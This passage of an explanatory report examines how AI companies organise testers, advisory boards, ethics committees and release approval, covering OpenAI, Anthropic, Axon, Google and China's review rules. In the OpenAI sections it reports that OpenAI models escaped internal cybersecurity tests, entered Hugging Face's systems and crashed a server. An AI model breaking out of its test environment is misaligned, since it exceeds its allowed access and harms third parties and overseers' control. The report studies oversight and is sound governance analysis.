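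The new guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls for them. A bank that buys the example company's agent can therefore apply the principle of effective challenge, but cannot cite this guidance as a rule for testing the agent. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and AI agents.

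Both versions draw on the experience of supervisors and banks, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of banks with and without separate validators. A bank can also compare the loan losses its model predicted with the losses that followed, but an AI company may not be able to tell a wrong refund from any other refund until someone reads the conversation. Its testers therefore need more access to logs than the bank analogy suggests.

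### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly moved safety staff from separate teams into larger groups. In 2024 the leaders of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety culture had come second to "shiny products", according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. It later dissolved its AGI Readiness team and, in early 2026, its mission alignment team, whose seven employees moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

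These closures are a poor measure of how many testers were lost, because Superalignment did research and the mission alignment team's job was to promote the company's stated mission. The two changes in the summer of 2026 are more directly relevant to testing.

In July, OpenAI's Chief Research Officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* adds that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would temporarily take over. In the same month, OpenAI models broke out of internal cybersecurity tests and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the company describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

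In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web and ETV Bharat that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Jain, by then described as head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputed the division of work by subject.

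The two accounts differ over whether a team still exists, but for a release review it matters more whether someone still combines the separate findings. The Next Web's original article, written before the denial, concluded that no single team now had a complete view. If the leads all report to Jain, she can combine their findings, but she would need the time and staff to notice, for example, that a model's hacking skills make a weakness in its self-improvement tests more serious.

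OpenAI defends the change by arguing that testers do better work near the people whose models they test. President Greg Brockman said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The argument has some merit. The Next Web observes that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, while the people who know the models best have no part in the assessments. After the Superalignment merger, several safety experts told The Information that a separate team could create an us-versus-them attitude. Testers who hear about a new training method months before the model is finished can also influence the method, rather than only object to the result.

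The case against this arrangement concerns disputes between safety and research staff. If the July reporting line still held in August, a dispute between Jain and a research lead would go to Glaese, who was responsible for both safety and research. She could settle it quickly, and perhaps well, but any delay to research would also set back her own work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group offers another route, which the section on release approval covers.

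Staff turnover also weakens testers' ability to challenge decisions, wherever they sit in the organisation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Heidecke, of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and of other senior people who worked on ethics and the company's mission. Their successors may be just as capable, but it takes time to earn standing inside a company.

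OpenAI's decision in early August to slow its next model is one piece of evidence that warnings still had some effect. The company had found that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level it called critical. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not say who made the decision, so it does not show whether the reorganised testers had the influence or someone above them did. Public information does not settle whether integration has helped or harmed OpenAI's reviews. On balance, moving testers closer to the work seems sensible, and a company can do that without also moving their pay, deadlines and final appeal into the same chain of command, which seems risky.

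### How to check testers' independence

The following questions apply wherever a company places the testers. They adapt the bank guidance's three conditions to a release review. A reader inside the company should be able to answer them from records in a day or two.

| Question | What to look at | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the testers' pay? | Bonus rules and the name of the person who writes the appraisals | A bonus that depends on the launch date or sales |
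| Who sets their budget? | Staff and computing time, and who can cut them mid-project | The head of the product under test can reassign either |
| Who sets their deadlines? | Planned and actual test dates for the last three releases | Builds arrive late and the launch date stays the same |
| What can they access? | The exact release build, the model without its filters, logs and past incidents | Builders choose which results or versions to share |
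| Whom can they go to if overruled? | A named person outside the release's chain of command, and past uses of that route | Their only appeal is to the manager who overruled them |
| What has changed because of them? | Releases that the company delayed, restricted or altered after a finding | Many serious findings and no changes |

Deadlines are easy to overlook because they can shorten a test without anyone overruling a tester. If the plan allows 15 working days for testing, but the build arrives eight working days late and the launch date is fixed, the testers have seven days left. They may then sign a truthful report that covers less than half the planned work. The example company's central test group should therefore count its 15 days from when the build arrives, and only the chief executive should be able to shorten that period, in writing.

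An empty record of changes may mean that the models were good, or that testers had learned not to raise problems. To find out which, a reader can ask for the serious findings from the last few releases and trace each one to a repair, a restriction or a signed decision to accept the risk. It also helps to ask the testers privately whether they left anything out of the report, and whom they would have told.

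## Setting up advisory boards and steering committees

The example company's testers can report a serious fault but cannot take two engineers off another project to repair it, whereas a steering committee can. The company could also set up an advisory board to give outside opinions on broader questions, such as whether an agent should ever refuse a refund without a person looking at the case. Such bodies are easy to announce, but whether they change anything depends largely on rules that look like formalities.

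### Purpose and legal form

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists six jobs such a board could do: advise the company's directors, oversee releases and publications, help to assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or receive complaints from staff who fear retaliation. These jobs need different people. A part-time board of professors can give useful advice on refusing refunds, but a review of risk management takes a lot of time, and most ethics board members lack the expertise for it. A board can also do harm if other teams rely on it and assess risks less thoroughly themselves.

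An internal board consists of employees, who know whom to ask and how the company works. But senior managers can dissolve the board, and its members' careers depend on people they may have to criticise. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that makes its decisions binding. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, has this form. Meta funds a trust, which funds a company that contracts with the board's members. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, it was the only ethics board that could bind its company, and it had no power over the release of models. If a company ignores a binding decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract.

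The outside boards at Google, Axon and OpenAI had no such power and could only advise.

### Choosing members and keeping them

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss difficult subjects such as facial recognition. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) named eight members and promised a report on the discussions and four meetings that year, starting in April.

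The council's membership caused problems immediately. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned on March 30. On April 1, thousands of employees circulated a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it.

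Schuett and colleagues conclude that the first appointments can determine whether a board survives. They recommend that a formation committee with enough time and expertise make these appointments, and that the board choose later members itself so that the company cannot gradually change the board's direction. A formation committee might have heard the objections to Kay Coles James before Google announced its AI ethics council in 2019, but it could not have settled the disagreement about whether she belonged on the council.

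They also advise letting a company remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision on the merits of a case. Short terms can defeat this protection. Google's first members were to serve only for 2019, so the company could have dropped a critic by choosing someone else for 2020. Members of Meta's board serve three-year terms, renewable twice.

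Most of the boards in the study had 10 to 20 members. A smaller board can agree more easily, but one member's conflict of interest affects it more. Management is more likely to listen to senior members, which matters a lot when the board can only advise.

### Information, pay and the cases a board receives

An outside board knows what is public and what the company chooses to share. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information, overstate it, send it late or bury it in long documents, sometimes without meaning to. They advise boards to compare several sources, including internal auditors and a few trusted employees. The right to question the testers without a manager present would probably help the board more than a longer briefing.

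Pay affects both independence and the time members can spend. Google's council was unpaid, according to Futurism. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, paid each member of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 per meeting. A member who attended both of the year's official meetings earned $15,000, plus travel expenses. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. Meta funds the board's trust several years in advance, which makes it harder for the company to threaten to withhold the next year's money.

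Modest pay makes it easier for board members to resign, but it covers few hours of work. After Google's council collapsed, one contributor to MIT Technology Review complained that ethics boards are "nobody's day job". A member who attends two meetings a year will not read 1,000 of an agent's conversations before giving an opinion on the agent.

Even a well-informed board can advise only on the cases that reach it, and this limit was the immediate cause of Axon's break with its board in 2022. According to the Policing Project, which staffed the board, the board had spent about a year on Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against it. The members knew Axon might proceed anyway, so they also worked out the controls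 a responsible pilot would need.

On June 2, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a different plan. Taser drones would be placed in advance in schools and other public places, surrounded by live-streaming cameras. Axon had never asked the board about this use. Nine members resigned on June 6, and they wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. The Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* gives the board's membership as 12. Schuett and colleagues count 11, but an 8–4 vote requires at least 12 members.

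Axon had promised to consult the board, but the company decided which matters to raise. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could meet at regular intervals and also on listed occasions, such as before a new model is deployed. They add that a board cannot respond properly to an emergency if it can hold extra meetings only at the company's request. A list that covered only new products might have missed the Axon case, because the weapon was much the same but its use had changed. The example company's list should therefore include new kinds of customer and new permissions, such as the first time the agent is allowed to change the name on a ticket.

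### Votes, publication and management's reply

Voting rules can allow a minority of members to commit the whole board. If seven of 12 members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, four votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that a very high quorum or majority can leave a board unable to decide anything. A deadlock blocks a release that needs the board's consent, but allows one that goes ahead unless the board objects.

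Axon's board voted 8–4, exactly a two-thirds majority, and Axon announced a much broader plan within weeks. A stricter voting rule would not have helped the board.

The board's ability to publish was more valuable. Its members had started a public report on the drone before the resignations, and those who resigned went on to publish their reasons for voting against it. Google had promised only a summary of its council's discussions. In a Vox article quoted by Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), Kelsey Piper wrote that a better board would publish specific recommendations, and Google would say whether it had followed them and why. Replying this way is a small burden for a company with good reasons, and outsiders can check the reply against what the company does next.

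Where a contract makes a board's decisions binding, Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the company's directors override a decision by the same majority that the board reached. If the board voted 8–4, two-thirds of the directors would have to agree to override it.

Without such rights, members can still go public or resign. By June 6, Axon had paused work on the drone, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The resignations probably contributed, although others had also criticised the plan. But members can resign only once, and the company then loses the advisers who know it best. Axon's next board, announced in late 2022, gives feedback on a limited number of products.

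Axon's first board seems to have influenced the company's products before members resigned. Those members credit the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media. They were judging their own work, but these were decisions about actual products.

Companies do not always keep following a board's advice after accepting it. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* reports that Barry Friedman, the former chair of Axon's advisory board, objected to the lack of public debate, testing and expert vetting. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, replied that the pilot was not a product launch. When a company accepts a board's advice, it should record how long the advice applies and whom it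 must consult before dropping it.

### OpenAI's outside councils and IBM's internal board

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of researchers and other experts on technology and mental health. Its members' job is to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy use of AI (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). OpenAI had said in an earlier announcement, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

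Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced an erotic mode for ChatGPT without telling his staff beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council's eight members reportedly warned unanimously that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to use the mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that OpenAI kept working on the mode despite the warning. At one point, the company's age check mistook about 12 percent of underage users for adults.

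The public learned of the warning from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI postponed the launch in early March 2026, citing other products, internal concerns and technical difficulties. By March 26 it had shelved the mode indefinitely after staff, investors and advisers objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The council may have helped stop the release, but outsiders cannot separate its influence from that of the investors or the faulty age check.

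OpenAI announced a second body, the Frontier Risk Council, on December 10, 2025, when it warned that its coming models could pose a high cybersecurity risk. Techzine's *OpenAI warns of cyber risks posed by new AI models* predicts that the council will play a central part in reducing such risks. But Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), published by Bloomberg, describes it as an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders who work closely with the company's teams. There appears to be no public account of the council changing, delaying or stopping a release. This is only weak evidence that it has had no effect, since its advice may have improved tests or filters without anyone announcing it. Formal power over releases lies with other bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the next section covers.

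Internal boards are even harder to judge from outside. In February 2024, IBM's AI Ethics Board published a paper on the opportunities and risks of foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on. The Chinese edition, *基础模型* (2024), credits two executive sponsors and 25 other members of the group that worked on it. The board can evidently get many people to work on a common position, but that isn't evidence that it has ever held back a product.

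The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for governing and building AI, describes ethics committees that approve and monitor projects and give feedback to project teams.

### China's required ethics committees

In China, trial measures on the ethics review of AI require companies, universities, and research and medical institutions that do AI work to set up an ethics committee. Ten government departments issued the measures on April 3, 2026, and they took effect the same day. They apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order, life or health. An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee cannot carry out a review, must use an outside service centre.

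Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an unofficial translation of China's AI ethics review measures. The measures leave some matters to general rules from 2023, which CSET translates into English in *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | At least seven, including experts in AI, ethics and law and people from other organisations; terms of up to five years |
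| Meetings | At least five members present, from the different specialisms; invited experts may advise but not vote |
| Decisions | Approve, approve after changes, or reject, normally within 30 days and by two-thirds of those present |
| Appeals | The applicant has three working days to appeal; if the grounds are sufficient, the committee decides again within seven |
| Low-risk cases | Two or more members may decide, but any doubt or disagreement sends the case to a full meeting |
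| Follow-up | Normally at least every 12 months; the committee may suspend or end a project |

When five members attend, approval and rejection each take four votes. Two members can therefore block either outcome, so a 3–2 split leaves the matter undecided.

Robustness comes under controllability and trustworthiness, one of six subjects the committee must focus on. The committee has to examine whether the model and system can cope with "open environments, extreme situations, and interfering factors". Open environments and extreme situations resemble distribution shift. "Interfering factors" could include deliberate attacks, though the article does not mention attackers. The committee also checks whether users can control and intervene in the system's basic operation, and whether there are plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies.

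The article does not specify a test, failure rate or sample size. The project leader applies with a plan that describes the algorithms, data sources and testing methods, among other things, so the committee may be reviewing planned tests before the model is finished. The project leader must report changes in risk promptly, but otherwise a year can pass before the next review, and a company may release several versions in that time. A committee that wants evidence of robustness should give its approval on the condition that it sees the test results before release.

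Some projects also need a second review by experts, organised by the authorities. These include systems that can influence public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are risks to safety or health. These projects are normally followed up at least every six months. If the example company developed its agent in China, the agent probably wouldn't need this second review, because it decides about refunds and bookings. The company would still have to check whether the agent's handling of personal data brings it under the ordinary review.

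These committees have more power than the outside boards at Google and Axon, but they normally work inside the organisation whose projects they review, and that organisation provides their staff, offices and money. The measures require the organisation to let them work independently, but it is not yet clear how far this happens in practice. In May 2026 the industry ministry began piloting the reviews in selected regions, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

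### What a steering committee can do

Researchers seem to have written little about steering committees at AI companies, so the main argument for them is their control over staff and schedules. Suppose the test group reports that the agent refunds whole bookings when a passenger has cancelled only one of several flights. A steering committee can assign two engineers that day, delay the launch by two weeks and tell the sales staff to stop quoting the old date, while an advisory board can only recommend a repair at its next meeting, which may be months away.

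A steering committee can also settle disputes between groups. Research may want to retrain the model, which would take three weeks and might fix related faults. Delivery may prefer to block these refunds in the payment software and pass the customers to human staff, which would take two days to set up. At the airline with 8,000 such conversations a month, staff would have to handle about 270 a day. Neither group's head can give the other orders, so without a committee the argument goes to the chief executive or continues until a decision has to be made for launch. The committee could decide to block the refunds in this version and retrain the model for the next, and assign people to both.

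The weakness of the arrangement is that members often have targets that a delay would hurt. Suppose two more weeks of testing would postpone $800,000 of revenue, and the testers think the extra time has a 20 percent chance of preventing a fault that would cost $6 million in wrong refunds and lost contracts. The expected saving is $1.2 million, so the company should wait.

The head of delivery may face different figures. If the whole $800,000 cost of waiting counts against delivery's target, but the company divides the cost of failures equally among its four groups, waiting saves delivery only $300,000 on average. Even an honest and careful head of delivery could then favour launching. The other heads have smaller reasons to favour it too, since waiting may require research to lend the testers computing time and operations to keep two versions running.

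A member of an ethics board should abstain when they have a conflict of interest, but on a steering committee that rule could leave only the head of the test group voting. The company can instead have members state how a decision affects their targets, and charge the full cost of a failure to everyone who voted for the release. The head of delivery would then compare $800,000 with $1.2 million. Keeping some questions out of the vote is also safer.

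### A charter for the example company

The following charter fits on one page. It assumes that a separate approving body decides on the release.

1. The committee sets priorities for each release, assigns staff and computing time, and settles disputes between groups. It does not approve releases.
2. The heads of research, engineering, operations, delivery and the central test group are members, with one vote each. Each names a deputy. The chief executive appoints a chair whose pay does not depend on sales or launch dates. The chair votes only to break a tie.
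3. The committee meets weekly, and within one working day if any member or the release owner asks. Four members make a quorum, and one must be the head of the test group or that person's deputy.
4. Two working days before a regular meeting, the release owner sends members the exact version, the planned and actual test dates, and all open faults. Members may question staff in any group directly.
5. A majority of those present decides. Before voting, members state how the decision would affect their own targets, and the minutes record it.
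6. If the head of the test group states in writing that planned tests are unfinished or a serious finding is open, the release date moves. It keeps moving until the tests are complete and the company has repaired the fault, restricted the release or had the approving body accept the risk in writing. The committee cannot vote to shorten the tests. Only the chief executive can do that, in writing and with reasons, and the auditor receives a copy the same day.
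7. The committee settles other disputes within three working days. A member may appeal once to the chief executive, and staff follow the committee's decision in the meantime.
8. If an outside adviser makes a recommendation about a release, the committee replies in writing within ten working days, says whether it will follow the advice and gives its reasons.
9. The chair sends the minutes to all members and the auditor within one working day. Only the chief executive can change this charter, and no change applies to a release already in testing.

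Clause 6 matters most in a dispute. If a build reaches the test group eight working days late and the four other heads vote to keep the launch date, they would win 4–1 under clause 5 alone. Under clause 6, however, the vote has no effect, and the launch is delayed by eight working days unless the chief executive shortens the tests.

The chief executive may have a good reason to do so, such as a retailer needing the agent before its holiday sales. But then one identifiable person has made the decision and explained it, and the auditor can ask about it the same day.

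The head of the test group could abuse the power to delay a release by treating minor errors, such as a wrong date format, as serious. The company should therefore define a serious finding in advance as evidence that the agent could cause one of the serious failures the company has listed. If the members disagree about whether a finding fits the definition, the release date should keep moving back while the chief executive decides.

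## Who approves a release at the leading companies

The example company's steering committee can change a release date but cannot approve the release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates approves it, and at Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with one other member of staff. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on who advises these people and who can overrule them.

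The rules deal mainly with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as the destabilisation of global systems. A model that issues twice as many wrong refunds as its predecessor could pass either review without anyone considering refunds. Some of the evidence concerns robustness. For example, OpenAI can support a release by showing that users cannot trick the model into helping with dangerous tasks. But a retailer that buys the model learns little from the approval about how the model will behave at its own service desk.

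### OpenAI's advisers and decision-makers

OpenAI's approval process starts with a Capabilities Report, in which staff state whether a model may have reached a level of ability that could lead to severe harm. A Safeguards Report then describes how that harm could happen, the measures against each possibility, how well those measures work and how much risk remains.

By August 2026, the research leads for the main areas of risk reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team for about five months, had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI, according to The Next Web.

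Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones. It also decides whether an unclear case falls under the framework.

The recommendation then goes to OpenAI's chief executive or a person he designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. This person can also decide without the group, so its members cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it, by declining to finish their review in order to block a release.

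OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A chair who kept opposing releases could lose the post within a year. The argument for letting an ethics board choose its own future members also applies to this group.

The group has some indirect influence because any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for some highly sensitive information. Employees could therefore find out if the chief executive had gone against the group, which would make it more awkward for him to do so.

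The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

OpenAI has since described the arrangement in two other documents. One is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. The subsidiary OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland with the EU's code of practice. OpenAI Ireland's directors also oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves a deployment.

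OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group assesses every deployment in scope. The word "may" could mean that OpenAI now consults the group less. But the sentence covers research, use by staff and public release together, so "may" could also mean that many smaller steps never needed the group's attention.

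The 2025 framework is also out of date. OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached the capability level it calls critical. The company was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, still citing the 2025 framework.

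### The dispute over OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit still appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, has assessed how well OpenAI is keeping to them. Several of the concessions concern releases:

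- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how the company handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models.
- The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require measures to reduce risk, including a halt to a release.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may observe meetings of the company's board.
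- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

On paper, OpenAI's concessions to two states bring the committee close to being a second approving body. The 2025 framework gives it much less power, mainly "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions. The concessions are also harder to undo than the framework, which OpenAI can rewrite itself.

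There is some evidence that the committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay of models, and that its requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Kolter is well placed to know and was testifying in court, but he has an interest in presenting his committee as effective. The public does not know when or why the committee used its power.

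Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. The members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. If such a committee received a 200-page report on safeguards three days before a launch, its members could probably do little more than question the people who wrote it.

The committee's independence is limited too. In September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, so every other committee member must have served on both. OpenAI had agreed to add a second nonprofit-only director by late October but had not yet named one. The overlap matters less in principle for safety than for other subjects, because the directors have to put the mission first in both roles. Even so, a company director who has just approved a sales plan may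 find it hard to delay the product a week later as a committee member.

The critics also object that the *Frontier Governance Framework* does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. This is partly a matter of drafting, since OpenAI refers readers to the older framework and says it will keep using both. But the critics are right that the omission matters for enforcement, because OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it fails to follow the newer document, whereas the older one is OpenAI's own policy.

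The most serious doubts about the OpenAI committee that can halt a release come from the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's models escaped from cybersecurity tests. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests, but advised that stopping them "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee at the time. If nobody did, its right to halt a release did not help, because the harm came from models still in testing. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

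OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right, so the public cannot settle the dispute. The company also has not explained which decisions count as safety and security matters. For example, if staff make a filter less sensitive because customers complain about blocked requests, OpenAI could call this a product decision and leave the committee out. Kolter's testimony makes it likely that the committee can delay a release it knows about, but it is much less clear how many important decisions reach the committee in time.

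### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic brings together the evidence on all its publicly available models in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, also reviews the assessment of misaligned models.

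The report and the internal comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two approve the report and decide on any development or deployment that follows from it. They promptly send their decision, the report and the comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body described below.

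The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure safety work has enough resources, and interprets the policy where it is unclear. The report needs approval from both people, so either can presumably refuse. Anthropic does not specify what happens if they disagree, or who appoints the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the officer's refusal may only delay approval.

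The Board and the Trust, as well as the two executives, have to explicitly approve the decision to go ahead only if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in it. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models pose much the same risk anyway.

Suppose Anthropic finds that a model would help criminals plan cyberattacks, but two competitors already sell models that help about as much. Withholding the model might then prevent few attacks. But each of the three companies could use the other two as its excuse, and none would hold back. It therefore makes sense to require consent from people who do not run the business before a release.

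The rule has a weakness, because the two executives approve the text that shows how much the argument about competitors matters. They could mention competitors briefly and base the case on the model's filters, even if competition was the real reason for going ahead. The Board, the Trust and at least 200 employees receive the full report, so someone might notice, but the executives would already have approved it by then.

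### What covers a single Anthropic release

A Risk Report covers the models in use on a certain date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic does not publish a new one for each model. If the company published a report in August and had another model ready in October, the requirements would depend on the model:

- If Anthropic judges the new model significantly more capable than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks when it releases it. This can be much shorter than a full Risk Report.
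- If the new model is only slightly more capable, the policy does not require a separate analysis. The model gets a system card, the public report on its tests and safeguards. The next Risk Report, due by February, then has to cover it if it is still in public use.
- If only Anthropic's staff use the model, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or of automating research.

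The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions between Risk Reports. The role of the Board and the Trust during that time is less certain, because their consent is tied to a Risk Report and the October release would not have a new one. If Anthropic justified that release mainly by pointing to competitors' models, it could seek consent from the Board and the Trust first, or argue that the rule applied only to the next report. Seeking consent first would fit the rule's purpose better. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the policy.

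Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model is "significantly more capable". A company in a hurry has a reason to call an improvement slight in its risk assessment, even if it calls the same improvement large in its advertising. Outsiders can easily check for this by comparing the two descriptions.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's greatest power is the right to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. It also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors (Anthropic, 2026).

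Dastin and Kerber report in *Qui contrôle l'IA puissante ?* that Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. They cite the company's filing for a share listing.

Appointing directors is a slow way to influence a release. If the two executives approved a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees could try to persuade the board to intervene. If the board refused, the trustees would have to change its membership, and by then customers might have been using the model for weeks. The appointment power probably has more effect before the executives decide, because the chief executive knows that the trustees choose most of the directors he answers to.

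According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must now brief it regularly. The policy does not require a release to wait for an outside review.

Anthropic can change all of these rules, and it issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that the policy therefore depends on trust in the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, although readers often got the impression that they were binding. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favours honesty about a company's constraints over promises the company would not keep, but notes that the new reports still rely largely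 on what Anthropic says about itself.

These criticisms are fair, but the two executives can only propose changes to the policy, which the Board approves after consulting the Trust. The policy is also voluntary. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that the company has a separate document for Californian and other legal requirements.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

At Google, the Launch Review forum approves models, and separate reviews cover the applications built on them. The AGI Futures Council has more senior members than the forum but can only advise.

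The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework said that "appropriate" governance bodies would approve the plan for dealing with a model that came close to a critical level in one of the most dangerous abilities. It named three councils as examples but didn't specify which of them had to agree.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2025 and has the same title as a later OpenAI document. Under Microsoft's framework, staff send their assessment of a model and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance. The recommendation has to argue that safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives or their delegates then decide. Microsoft places the process under internal audit and board oversight, which gives the company a form of the third line of defence described earlier.

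Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, gives the decision to a leadership team. Research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. The leaders can then approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta reorganised its AI work six months later, so the leadership team's members may have changed.

The table compares the approval process at the five companies. The entries for Microsoft and Meta follow their 2025 documents.

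| Company | Prepares the evidence | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule | Learns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and research staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Employees who ask for a summary |
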